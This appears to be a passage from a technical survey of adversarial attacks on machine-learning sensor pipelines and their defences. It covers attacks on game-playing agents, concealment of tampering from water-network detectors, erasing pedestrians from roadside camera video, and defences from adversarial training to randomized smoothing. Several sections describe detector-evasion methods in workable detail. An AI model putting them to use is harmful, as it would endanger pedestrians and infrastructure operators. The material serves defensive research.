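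The SHIFT-I results include scores without an attack only for the undefended DQN. In earlier tests by Sun and Zheng, the two versions of DP-DQN scored 19.9 and 20.8 in Pong and 28.8 and 31.2 in Freeway without an attack. Under SHIFT-I, DP-DQN lost every point in Pong and about two thirds of its score in Freeway.

Sun and Zheng mention that in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, an agent that always moves forward scores about 21. DP-DQN scored no higher than that under SHIFT-O and much lower under SHIFT-I. Like the traffic controllers that did worse than a fixed timetable, it would have done at least as well by ignoring its observations.

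Results from the same game allow a direct comparison with older attacks on DP-DQN. The middle column is the share of steps on which the attack changed the action.

| Attack | Actions changed | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, up to 15/255 per pixel | 3.2% | 29.0 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 26.9% | 27.2 |
| SHIFT-O | 22.8% | 21.8 |
| SHIFT-I | 51.4% | 10.6 |

Rotating the picture changed more actions than SHIFT-O did but caused less damage. Judging an attack or a defence by how often the action changes, which is close to what MAD maximises, can therefore give the wrong impression of the harm.

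Sun and colleagues' claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences and cuts returns by more than half is too strong. When SHIFT-O altered only the most important quarter of the frames, DMBP still scored 31.0 in Freeway and 65.4 in Doom, close to the scores without an attack. Occasional true frames seem to help a lot. SHIFT-I at the same setting is not a fair comparison, because it shows imaginary frames between the harmful ones, so the controller never receives a true frame. Each figure comes from only ten runs, and some of the Doom scores vary by more than 170 points.

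SHIFT assumes a powerful attacker who knows the true state in real time, has the victim's policy and defences, and can replace the whole frame. Someone who controls the link between the camera and the controller could replace the frame, but paint on a lens or a printed patch could not. The tests used greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, and generating convincing high-resolution video from several cameras at once would be harder.

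Even so, SHIFT may understate what an attacker with that access could do. Its guidance uses the victim's policy and value function but has no separate term for the defender's diffusion model. Sun and colleagues tuned the guidance strength for different defences, so the attack is partly adapted to them, but an attack with exact gradients through DMBP or DP-DQN could lower the scores further.

Li and colleagues didn't test MDRC against anything like SHIFT. Traffic readings may be easier to fake than video, because an attacker needs only a few dozen plausible numbers. An empty approach is a normal reading for a traffic sensor, so a recovery model trained on normal traffic would be unlikely to correct a false one.

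## Can the system tell that an input or its reconstruction is false?

A front end that could detect false data could reject it, or repair only the inputs that need it. To detect false data, it can compare the data with a model of normal inputs, the measurements it kept, other sensors or earlier frames, and further reconstructions of the same input.

### What each test compares, and what it misses

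The residual test measures how far an input is from its own reconstruction. It uses an autoencoder trained on normal data alone, which reproduces unusual readings badly. If s holds the n current readings and o the autoencoder's output, the system raises an alarm when

(1/n) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − oᵢ)² > θ

where θ is a threshold set from the errors on normal data. The test misses any false input that the autoencoder reproduces well. A picture of an empty road is a normal picture, even if a pedestrian should be in it. SHIFT, the attack that replaces a controller's frames, searches for false frames with a low residual.

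A data-consistency test raises an alarm when

‖M ⊙ (R(y, M) − y)‖ > τ

for a chosen tolerance τ. This catches a front end that changes good measurements, but it ignores everything in the gap. RePaint pastes the known pixels back at the end, so it always passes. The test also assumes that the kept measurements are true. If the attacker has altered the pedestrian's visible shoe, a fill that agrees with the altered shoe passes.

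Cross-checks predict each reading from other sensors or from the recent past. The Graph Deviation Network (GDN), a detector for sensor networks, learns which sensors depend on one another and predicts each one's next reading. With e as the size of the prediction error for one sensor, it raises an alarm when

(e − median) / IQR > λ

The median and the interquartile range (IQR, the spread of the middle half) describe that sensor's errors over time, and λ is the threshold. A cross-check misses false readings that agree with each other and anything the other sensors don't measure. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) derived physical rules from the data of WADI, a water-distribution testbed in Singapore. The rules covered only 3 of 14 attacks because some flows have no meter.

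If the front end is random, the system can run it K times and measure how much the results differ. For pixel i, with Rₖ,ᵢ as its value in run k and R̄ᵢ as the average, the disagreement is

uᵢ = √[(1/K) · Σₖ (Rₖ,ᵢ − R̄ᵢ)²]

and the system raises an alarm when it is too high. Leaves and gravel can differ harmlessly from run to run, so comparing the detected objects may work better than comparing pixels. Agreement doesn't prove that the fill is right, though. If a model puts an empty road behind the paint 95% of the time, eight runs will all show an empty road with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. An attacker who uses EOT pushes the average over many runs towards the same wrong answer, which may also make the runs agree more. There is little published evidence on how this test holds up under attack.

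A wrong fill can pass all of these tests at once. If the paint covers the pedestrian from the moment she steps off the kerb, and the front end fills in an empty road, the picture looks normal, agrees with every visible pixel, and matches the earlier frames. If the model gives an empty road a very high probability, its samples also agree with one another. Only a measurement that she affects, such as a lidar reflection, could reveal the mistake.

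### False readings in the detector's blind spot

Attackers can also construct false readings that a detector can't see. The simplest case comes from power grids, where the sensor readings are z = Hx + e. Here x is the state of the grid, the matrix H describes how the sensors respond to it, and e is noise. The operator computes the best-fitting state x̂ and checks the residual z − Hx̂. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, the best-fitting state becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

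(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual doesn't change, so the attacker can shift the estimated state by c without raising an alarm. To do this, the attacker must control every sensor whose entry in Hc isn't zero.

Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, extend this idea to learned detectors and learned downstream models. Let b be the attacker's changes to the readings they control. To first order, b changes the residual by Jb and the downstream output by uᵀb. The visibility margin is the least change in the residual that goes with one unit of harm:

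Γ = min ‖Jb‖, subject to uᵀb = 1

For example, a pipe might have two thermometers, with a detector that checks the difference between their readings and a controller that uses their average. An attacker who raises both readings by 5 degrees raises the average by 5 and leaves the difference at zero, so Γ = 0. An attacker who controls only one thermometer has to change its reading by 2 degrees to move the average by 1, which changes the difference by 2, so Γ = 2.

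Chebolu and colleagues tested a detector on data from a hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. It flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel, with a false alarm rate of 3.18%. They then paired groups of one to four channels with four downstream tasks. In 64.7% of these pairings, an attacker could change the downstream output without changing the residual to first order. The detector kept only 8 of the 85 residual values, and keeping all 85 removed the exact blind spots.

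An attacker can also exploit changes that the detector responds to only weakly. In a comparison where the detector had no exact blind spots, attacks that followed the steepest increase in harm raised an alarm in at least 94.8% of cases, while attacks that gave up some harm to be harder to detect did so in about half. Even when computed on substitutes for the exact models, some trained on only 10% of the data, these attacks kept more than a third of their effect.

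An independent measurement can remove a blind spot. Chebolu and colleagues studied a crop-yield model with five data sources and found harmful blind spots in 6 of the 31 possible groups of sources. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced the six to two, and also checking the planted area directly removed the remaining two.

### Hiding an attack on a water network

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) is the founding study of attacks on the residual test. In a water network, local controllers run the pumps and valves and send their readings to a central computer, which runs the detector. The attacker is already tampering with the water system and alters these readings to hide the tampering from the detector.

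Erba and colleagues used two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated network and has 43 variables, a year of normal data and 14 attacks. They regenerated the attacks because the original data already included concealment, and recorded a reading every 15 minutes. WADI comes from the real testbed and has 82 sensors that report every second, 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks over two days.

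The detector's threshold was the 99.5th percentile of its errors on the training data. To reduce false alarms, it averaged the error over 45 minutes for BATADAL and one minute for WADI. Without concealment, it flagged 60% of attacked time steps on BATADAL and 68% on WADI (its recall), with a false alarm rate of about 1% on each.

In one of two attacks designed to hide the tampering, the white-box attacker has a copy of the detector. The attacker finds the reading with the largest error and tries other values from that sensor's normal range until the error falls. The attacker repeats this until the total error is below the threshold or the search reaches its limit.

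The black-box attacker records normal traffic and trains their own autoencoder, a learned reconstruction model, on it. They pass the suspicious readings through this model to make the false data look normal before sending it on. A final step corrects impossible values, such as a pump that is half on.

A replay attack, the usual benchmark, instead sends old readings from the same time of day. The table shows the detector's recall, so a lower figure means the attack is better hidden.

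| Sensors the attacker can alter | Data | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | BATADAL | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All | WADI | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Those of one controller | BATADAL | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Those of one controller | WADI | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

In the last two rows, the black-box attacker can read every sensor but alter only some. When the attacker could read only the sensors they altered, recall was 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI.

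Replay works very well if the attacker controls every sensor. With only some of the sensors, it can create new anomalies, because yesterday's tank level may not fit today's pump flows. In one BATADAL test, replay raised the detector's recall until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 variables. Partial replay is unreliable, but it doesn't always backfire. When Erba and colleagues replayed one controller's sensors on BATADAL, recall fell to 0.36, nearly as low as under their own attacks. Their results therefore don't fully support their conclusion that replay backfires when the attacker controls less than about 95% of the sensors.

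The researchers also tried the attacks on the running testbed. The detector caught four of five acts of tampering when they were not concealed and none when they were. The attacker could alter every sensor in this trial, and the researchers simulated the interception. The trial therefore shows that the calculation is fast enough for a running system, but not that breaking into the network would be easy.

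### What has changed since

Erba and Tippenhauer later completely evaded a wide range of detectors, including some that don't use neural networks, in *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems*. *Assessing Model-Free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* tests six detectors with attacks that each break one kind of consistency (over time, between sensors, or in the overall statistics) to determine which kinds each detector actually checks.

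An attacker can also exploit a cross-check between sensors. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) presents BETA, an attack for cases where the operator has fully protected the most important sensor. BETA alters the readings of a few other sensors that the detector uses to predict the protected one, which can hide a real anomaly there or create a false one. It lowered the F1 scores of GDN and a related detector by 36–50% on average across three datasets. Protecting a tank's level sensor therefore isn't enough if the detector checks it against unprotected flow meters.

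An attack doesn't have to falsify any values. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) presents an attack on intrusion detection that changes only the arrival times of network data, so a check on the values alone wouldn't detect it.

One proposed fix for the residual test checks where the error is concentrated as well as how large it is. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) applies this to network traffic. An attacker who knew about this check could search for inputs whose error concentration also looks normal, so the check too needs to be tested against adaptive attacks.

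New detectors are still often tested on old attacks. *PIA* (2026) uses BATADAL with its original 14 attacks, most of which are concealed by replaying or shifting readings. A detector that does well on them can handle some concealment, but that concealment wasn't optimised against the detector. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compared eleven detectors after contaminating their training data and found that strong results on clean data didn't predict which would remain reliable.

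### AD² and known camera attacks

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack detector for cars in which one learned system turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. The detector receives the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views. A small network turns each image into 64 numbers. One attention module compares the three cameras, and another compares the two moments. The detector then labels the input as "benign" or as one of three attacks.

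Sahu and colleagues simulated three attacks in the driving simulator CARLA. Poltergeist uses sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. SNAL adds small digital changes that make a detector report objects that aren't there. ESIA uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the image.

AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. CyberDet, an earlier detector, reached 98.1% accuracy but labelled about 2.5% of the benign samples as attacks, or about one false alarm every two seconds at the simulator's 20 frames a second.

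AD²'s perfect score leaves a lot of uncertainty about its false-alarm rate, because only 1,780 of the samples were benign. If they were independent, zero false alarms would mean that the true rate could still be as high as 0.17% at 95% confidence, or about two false alarms a minute. The benign samples all came from one route, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The detector had also trained on the same three attacks, on a different route. Sahu and colleagues tried another method that learns only what normal images look like. It separated the blurred images fairly well, but SNAL and ESIA images looked much like clean ones. AD²'s success therefore shows that it can recognise attacks it was trained on, but not that it can recognise false images in general.

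None of the attackers adapted to AD². Sahu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That argument is reasonable for Poltergeist and ESIA but not for SNAL, which changes the digital image directly. An attacker with that access could search for changes that mislead the car but that AD² labels benign.

### Removing a pedestrian with real background

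An edit can look natural without a generative model. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker has broken into the computer beside a fixed roadside camera. The attack locates each pedestrian with an object detector, finds the most recent earlier frame in which no detected person overlapped that part of the picture, and copies the background from that frame over the pedestrian.

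To hide the edge, the attack blends the copy into a border of width p around it. At distance d from the copied area, the copy's share of the blend is

φ(1 − d/p), with φ(x) = x²(3 − 2x)

so it falls smoothly from 1 at the edge to 0 at the outer limit. The attack tries several widths and keeps the one with the least visible seam.

Hasan and colleagues tested the attack on 191 frames from an intersection in South Carolina. With the detector YOLO26, it removed 97.6% of the pedestrian detections at 1280 by 720 pixels and 91.2% at 1920 by 1080. It removed every detected pedestrian in 94.5% of the frames at the lower resolution and 89.0% at the higher. Someone who has stood in one place since the recording began is harder to remove because there is no earlier clean background, and the success rates exclude such frames. Processing took 0.07 to 0.17 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor.

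Three forensic models for detecting edited images did no better than guessing, with accuracy of 50–55% on a test set in which half the images were edited. Two had F1 scores of about 0.67, which is what a model would get by calling every image edited.

The residual test would probably fare no better, because the copied background is a real image of the same place under nearly the same light. A data-consistency test has no gap to examine, because the altered pixels arrive as measurements. Earlier frames might help if they show a pedestrian walking into the road before she vanishes. They don't help if the attack removes her from the first frame in which she appears, because the system never starts tracking her.

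The copying may leave a trace because a camera's noise changes from frame to frame, while the middle of the copied area repeats the old pixel values exactly. A search for exact repeats could catch this version of the attack if the video hadn't been compressed in between, but the attacker could add fresh noise to evade the search. Hasan and colleagues tested no checks over time and used only one frame every two seconds, so it's unclear from their results whether the edits flicker in continuous video. They recommend checks over time and between sensors. With a lidar or a second camera on a separate computer, the attacker would have to falsify both views consistently.

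### Why almost all alarms are false

Even a detector that catches most attacks can produce alarms that are nearly always wrong. If p is the share of frames that an attacker has altered, d the share of those that the detector catches, and q its false alarm rate on clean frames, then

share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·q)

If one frame in 100,000 is altered, and a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, about 0.09% of its alarms are correct. A million frames contain 10 altered ones, of which the detector catches 9, while raising about 10,000 false alarms. At 30 frames a second, it raises roughly 1,080 false alarms an hour.

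*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument for computer networks and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. In the example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 9 in a million for half of the alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low would take about 330,000 independent clean frames with no alarms, nearly 190 times as many frames as AD² had.

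This problem is hard to see on benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. On BATADAL, 90% of the alarms from Erba and colleagues' detector were real. That figure, combined with the detector's recall and false alarm rate, implies that roughly 13% of the time steps were under attack. If only one step in 100,000 were under attack, about 0.06% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

If alarms trigger the reconstruction, it will run almost entirely on clean data. In the example, about 10,000 of the 10,009 repairs would be unnecessary. A repair that spoils 1% of those clean frames would cause 100 errors and prevent at most 9. It would have to spoil fewer than 0.09% to prevent more errors than it causes. This counts every error equally, but an attacker would choose the frames where an error does the most harm, so a somewhat worse repair could still be worthwhile. The same arithmetic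 applies to PULSAR-Net, which runs only after a separate detector has reported jamming.

A second check on each alarm reduces false alarms, but usually not enough. In a preliminary test on BATADAL data, *HydroJEV* (2026) used a second model to overrule alarms from a simple rule. The false alarm rate fell from 25.6% to 7.0%, while 81.2% of attack windows still raised an alarm. At those rates, if one window in 100,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 8,600 would be real. The test had only 43 harmless windows, of which 11 raised false alarms before the second check and 3 after it.

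### Waiting for several frames

A system can also wait for an alarm to persist. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (2025), which tests a detector for industrial systems, treats a log as attacked only if at least 100 consecutive segments look anomalous. The BATADAL attacks last between 24 and 110 hours, so a 45-minute delay matters little there, but a car has much less time to react.

If a camera system requires three alarms in a row before it responds, and errors on different frames are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 1% to one in a million. A detector that catches 90% of attacked frames would catch 0.9³, or 73%, of three-frame sequences in a continuous attack. If one in 100,000 sequences is attacked, about 88% of alarms are real. At 30 frames a second, the third frame arrives 67 milliseconds after the first, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 0.9 metres. Waiting for 30 frames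 takes almost a second, or 13 metres of travel. It would also catch only about 4% of 30-frame attack sequences, because a single missed frame resets the count.

But false alarms often aren't independent, because a cause such as glare from a wet road can last for many frames. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, then 0.81% of clean three-frame sequences still raise an alarm, and the share of alarms that are real falls back to 0.09%. In Erba and colleagues' live trial, the detector averaged its error over five minutes but still raised two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours of normal operation.

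An attacker who knows that a system responds only after three alarms in a row can avoid a response by attacking intermittently. Even a perfect detector would not trigger the response, because the attacked frames are never consecutive. Sahu and colleagues blurred only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, and the driving score of one system fell from 100 to 36. That result comes from a single route, and the scores varied a lot between settings.

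The defender could instead require two alarms within 22 frames, which would catch this pattern in about a second. But if false alarms occur independently in 1% of frames, 2% of clean 22-frame windows would also meet that condition.

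## Which changes make the reconstruction harder to attack?

When most alarms are false, a defender may do better to make the reconstruction itself harder to steer. The amplification limit restricts how far this can go. A repair can remove sensitivity that the front end doesn't need, but removing more than that also removes detail.

### Training the reconstructor on attacks

Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, proposed adversarial training for reconstruction networks at a time when researchers had published attacks on them but no defences. With A as the measurement process and θ as the weights of the network R, training solves

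minimise over θ the average over scenes x of: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ ‖R(Ax) − x‖² + λ · ‖R(Ax + δ) − x‖² ]

The first term keeps the network accurate on clean measurements. The second trains it on the worst perturbation δ within the budget ε, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The perturbation is added to the measurements, whereas Antun and colleagues searched for changes to the image. Raj and colleagues show why this matters with a sensor that records two values and multiplies the second by a factor a. If a is 0.05, an exact reconstruction multiplies the second reading by 20. Changing the true second value by 0.1 then changes the output by only 0.1, which looks harmless, but changing the reading by the same amount changes the output by 2.

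Finding the worst δ separately for each training image takes a lot of computation, so Raj and colleagues trained a second network to produce it. This network receives the measurements and returns a perturbation meant to increase R's error, while R learns to withstand it. R trains on clean data alone for the first rounds, because perturbations computed against an untrained network are useless.

For a linear reconstruction, they worked out the exact solution. In the example with two values, with ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, training lowers the second multiplier from 1/a = 20 to

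a / (a² + ε²/2) ≈ 6.7

The false reading now moves the output by 0.67 instead of 2, but the reconstruction also returns only a third of the true second value. Regularising the three-sensor example had the same effect. If the sensor weakened neither value much, the trained multiplier would be close to the exact one, so the protection would reduce accuracy only slightly.

Raj and colleagues tested the scheme on handwritten digits, faces and low-dose CT scans. The test was adaptive because they attacked each trained network with its own gradients. They reported a significant gain in robustness over other training methods.

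Saberi and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of MoDL, an MRI reconstruction network that alternates learned refinement with data-consistency steps. They used knee scans with a quarter of the usual measurements, and the attack changed each value of the network's input image by up to 1% of the intensity range. PSNR under attack was 16.30 dB for the ordinary network and 33.99 dB for the adversarially trained one. Retraining took about 20 hours and made the images blurrier. When the attack was twice as strong as the one used in training, the retrained network's PSNR fell to 30.91 dB. Their description of the attack doesn't specify whether they recomputed it for the retrained network. If they reused perturbations made for the ordinary one, the retrained network's figures are too favourable.

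### Checking an MRI scan against a simulated one

Saberi and colleagues' own defence, which they first published in 2025, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its input. It relies on their finding that most of the error from an attack ends up in the k-space lines that the scanner skipped. The defence works in five steps:

1. The network reconstructs an image from the recorded lines, Ω.
2. The defence simulates another scan of that image with a different set of lines, Δ, which includes some that the scanner skipped.
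3. The network reconstructs a second image from the simulated scan.
4. The defence compares the second image with the original measurements on the recorded lines. For a clean scan they agree closely. After an attack, the simulated scan contains the errors from the skipped lines, so the second image no longer fits.
5. The defence changes the input slightly to reduce the disagreement, keeps the total change within a fixed limit, and starts again from step 1.

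If P_Ω takes the k-space lines Ω from an image, the disagreement is

C(y) = average over Δ of ‖y − P_Ω R(P_Δ R(y))‖

The search for a better input runs projected gradient descent, the standard attack, in the opposite direction. Saberi and colleagues get the alternative sets by shifting the recorded pattern one line at a time and always keeping the 24 central lines. With a quarter of the lines recorded, this gives three sets.

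On the attacked knee scans, the search-based defence reached 35.14 dB, about 1 dB more than adversarial training. On brain scans it reached 36.41 dB, compared with 34.03 dB for adversarial training. Combining the two methods gave a better result than the search alone on knees (36.57 dB) but a worse one on brains (35.63 dB). On clean scans, the search stops after about one round and leaves the image almost unchanged.

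In these results, the defence is given the attack's budget. The blind version starts with a wide search limit and narrows it until the disagreement stops falling, then adjusts the step size in the same way. Reconstruction quality was only slightly lower with the blind version, falling from 35.14 to 34.72 dB on knee scans. For an attack computed directly in k-space, it fell from 34.21 to 33.73 dB.

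Results varied more between networks. PSNR under attack rose from 19.63 to 34.81 dB for one recurrent network but only from 24.24 to 29.52 dB for E2E-VarNet.

#### The adaptive test

Saberi and colleagues also designed an attack for someone who knows the defence. It maximises

‖R(y + δ) − R(y)‖² + λ · C_T(y + δ)

where C_T is the disagreement that remains after T rounds of the defence. They computed exact gradients through all T rounds, using checkpointing to save memory, and gave the attacker the noise values that the defence adds to its simulated scans. On 75 knee images, the defence scored 34.69 dB against the ordinary attack and 34.01 dB against the adaptive one with T = 100.

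The defence has to run until it converges. Against an attack designed for 10 rounds, it scored 34.34 dB when it converged, after 119 rounds on average, but only 29.47 dB when it stopped after 10. A full run is too slow for a car, though perhaps not for a hospital. It took 6.78 minutes and 21.3 GB of memory, compared with about 2.4 seconds and 0.7 GB for the adversarially trained network.

This is a stronger test than most defences have faced, but it doesn't directly maximise the error of the final, corrected image. The first term measures the error without the defence. The second rewards inputs on which the defence can't restore agreement, which steers the search away from false images that are self-consistent.

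Satisfying the defence's consistency check doesn't require a good reconstruction if two realistic images have nearly the same recorded lines. Saberi and colleagues argue that it does, and that an attacker can fool the defence only by satisfying the check. However, an attack could add a small false tumour that hardly affects the recorded lines. The simulated scan would contain the tumour, the second image might well show it again, and that image would still match the original measurements. An attack that maximised the error in a chosen region of the corrected image would test this, and could use the same gradient code.

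#### Can it protect a filled hole?

The defence also works for inpainting if the front end has a data-consistency step. Saberi and colleagues kept a random 30% of the pixels in photographs of faces and trained a network to fill in the rest. On 200 attacked images, the defence raised PSNR from 24.05 to 30.69 dB, but the researchers report no adaptive attack for this task.

The method suits scattered missing pixels because the filled pixels can serve as simulated measurements for the other pixels. If paint covers a pedestrian in one solid block, a simulated mask would have to reveal the filled block and hide the road around it. The network could then reproduce the road correctly from a filled block that wrongly shows an empty crossing, and the check would not detect the error.

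An ordinary diffusion purifier helped much less with MRI. In a separate test on knee scans, Saberi and colleagues put one in front of MoDL and retrained MoDL to work with it. This raised PSNR under attack from 15.01 to 20.14 dB, while their own defence raised it to 30.88 dB. The diffusion model was trained on complete images, but MoDL's input contains overlapping ghost copies caused by the missing lines. A purifier that removes these copies also removes information that MoDL needs.

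### Three redesigned purifiers

For image classifiers, researchers have changed the purifier itself. ADBM retrains the diffusion model on attacked images, and TARO combines light and heavy denoising. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) replaces random denoising with a deterministic search. The table gives the strongest reported test on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

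| Defence | Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, five denoising steps | PGD with full gradients | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| ADBM, five denoising steps | PGD with full gradients | 91.9% | 47.7% |
| TARO-2 | AutoAttack with full gradients | 90.6% | 71.1% |
| TARO-2-AA | AutoAttack with full gradients | 91.0% | 87.5% |
| PurSAMERE | BPDA with the identity | 84.6% | 67.9% |

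Only the first two rows are directly comparable. The others use different attacks and a smaller classifier.

#### ADBM: a bridge from attacked to clean images

DiffPure's denoiser has learned only from clean images with noise, so it works well only if the noise makes attacked and clean images nearly indistinguishable. In ADBM, Li and colleagues train the denoiser to start from a noisy attacked image and end at the clean one. If a is the attack's perturbation, the training image at step t is

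xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε + cₜ · a

cₜ = ᾱ_T · (1 − ᾱₜ) / [√ᾱₜ · (1 − ᾱ_T)]

At the last step T, cₜ equals √ᾱ_T, so the image contains the whole attack, scaled down by the same factor as the rest of the image. At step 0, cₜ is zero and the image is clean. The network learns to predict the random noise plus a share of the attack, so subtracting its prediction removes some of both. Li and colleagues chose cₜ so that the purifier can run without being given a.

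Each training attack takes three gradient steps that increase the classifier's error on the denoised image, while the noise and the time step stay fixed. The classifier doesn't change. Retraining the diffusion model takes about a tenth as many steps as its original training.

ADBM's robust accuracy is 5.5 points higher than DiffPure's, but its accuracy on clean images is 0.6 points lower. Both robust accuracies have an uncertainty of about 2 points, so the gain is probably real but modest. ADBM still scored 45.7% with one denoising step instead of five, which is much faster than DiffPure's original 100 steps.

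The best adversarially trained classifier in the same comparison scored far higher on this attack, at 70.72%. But it had trained only on attacks that limit the change to each value. Under other kinds of limit, it scored 8.48% (an ℓ1 budget of 12) and 28.98% (an ℓ2 budget of 1). ADBM had also trained only on attacks that limit the change to each value, but it scored 49.6% and 63.3% under the same two budgets. Purification therefore has an advantage when the defender can't predict the type of attack.

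Black-box attacks, which don't use gradients, hardly affected either purifier. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ADBM averaged 93.21% accuracy under four such attacks and DiffPure averaged 92.20%, both within 2 points of their clean accuracy. A defender who ran only these tests would have learned little about the weaknesses that attacks with full gradients reveal.

#### TARO: combining coarse and fine denoising

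TARO, by Wesego and Rooshenas, adjusts the image gradually. In each round it makes two denoised versions of the current image, a fine one (u_fine) after adding light noise and a coarse one (u_coarse) after adding heavier noise. TARO then moves the image towards

u_coarse + γ · (u_fine − u_coarse)

With γ between 0 and 1, the target is a blend of the coarse and fine versions. Wesego and Rooshenas set γ to 1.4, which exaggerates the details that the coarse version lost. If a pixel is 100 in the coarse version and 110 in the fine one, its target is 114. TARO-2-AA adds another network, trained on example attacks, that estimates how likely a change to the image is to be an attack.

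TARO-2 had a robust accuracy of 88.27% in the main test, but the attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient. AutoAttack with gradients through the whole purifier lowered it to 71.09% on 128 images. Even this figure may overstate TARO-2's robustness, because AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD against DiffPure. No published test of TARO combines PGD, averaging and full gradients.

The original test of CLIPure, another purifier that adjusts the image step by step, had the same kind of gradient fault as MimicDiffusion's. When Wesego and Rooshenas corrected the fault, robust accuracy fell from 91.1% to 0.0% in one version of CLIPure and from 88.0% to 0.0% in another.

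Under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, which defeats DiffPure, TARO-2-AA kept 90.10%. Plain TARO-2 was not tested on this attack, either directly or with perturbations transferred from DiffPure. The 90.10% figure comes from 64 images in three trials, a sample size that gives a 95% range of roughly 80% to 95%. More importantly, the attack did less damage to TARO-2-AA than AutoAttack did. Perturbations computed on DiffPure and transferred to TARO-2-AA left it at 94.7%, so computing them on TARO-2-AA itself added little. Either the defence is unusually good against smooth distortions, or the attack's gradients were poor. An attack confirmed to use full gradients, run on a few hundred images, would help to settle which.

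The extra computation is moderate for small images. Five rounds of TARO-2 on 128 images took 1.38 seconds on an A100 processor, or about 11 milliseconds per image. The accuracy tests used 20 rounds and averaged 20 runs, which would take about 0.9 seconds per image if the time grows in proportion. Frames from a driving camera would probably take longer because they are far larger than these 32-by-32-pixel images.

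#### PurSAMERE: searching for a stable image

So that the defence doesn't depend on secret noise, Hoang and colleagues fix the noise in advance and assume that the attacker knows it. Their purifier looks for a nearby image that a denoiser leaves almost unchanged. With D as the denoiser and ξ as random noise, it minimises

E(x; σ) = average over ξ of ‖x − D(x + σξ)‖² / σ²

This error tends to be low for ordinary images and higher for attacked ones. Hoang and colleagues show that minimising this error for small σ pushes the image towards a peak in the density of natural images, where they expect the classifier to be more reliable.

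A learned denoiser can also create narrow dips in the error where no natural image lies. To avoid these, each step of the search first moves the image a short distance in the direction that increases the error most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original position. The search therefore favours wide dips, where neighbouring images also have a low error. It runs through 232 noise levels, from heavy to light, and stays within a set radius of the received image.

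The radius controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In a shorter test with 20 attack steps, a radius of 2 gave a clean accuracy of 91.18% and a robust accuracy of 48.17%. A radius of 3 gave 85.68% and 69.08%.

These results and the 67.9% in the table come from BPDA with the identity as the substitute gradient. BPDA greatly overstated DiffPure's robustness, so PurSAMERE's figures are weak evidence. Hoang and colleagues compare them with ADBM's 47.7% and label both as BPDA results, but ADBM's figure comes from full gradients. PurSAMERE's apparent 20-point lead may therefore be due to the weaker attack used on it.

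Because the search is deterministic, an attacker doesn't need to average over runs. Differentiating through 232 steps would require second derivatives and checkpointing, but Wesego and Rooshenas differentiated through a similar, shorter search. The defence is also slow, because each step computes two gradients and averages each over four noise samples. Purifying one image therefore takes 1,856 passes through the denoiser, forwards and backwards.

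### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how good the attacker's gradients are. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, denoises and classifies them, and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how large a perturbation can be without changing that result. Others later added the denoiser so that an ordinary classifier could handle the noisy copies.

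Suppose that the correct class wins with probability p when the noise has standard deviation σ. A perturbation of ℓ2 size r shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs by r. However the denoiser and classifier behave, the probability can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The correct class keeps its majority until this reaches one half, which gives

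radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

This is the binary bound, which treats all the wrong classes as one class. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. A perturbation of size 1 could lower the winning class's probability from 99% to no lower than 63%, so the vote would still be correct.

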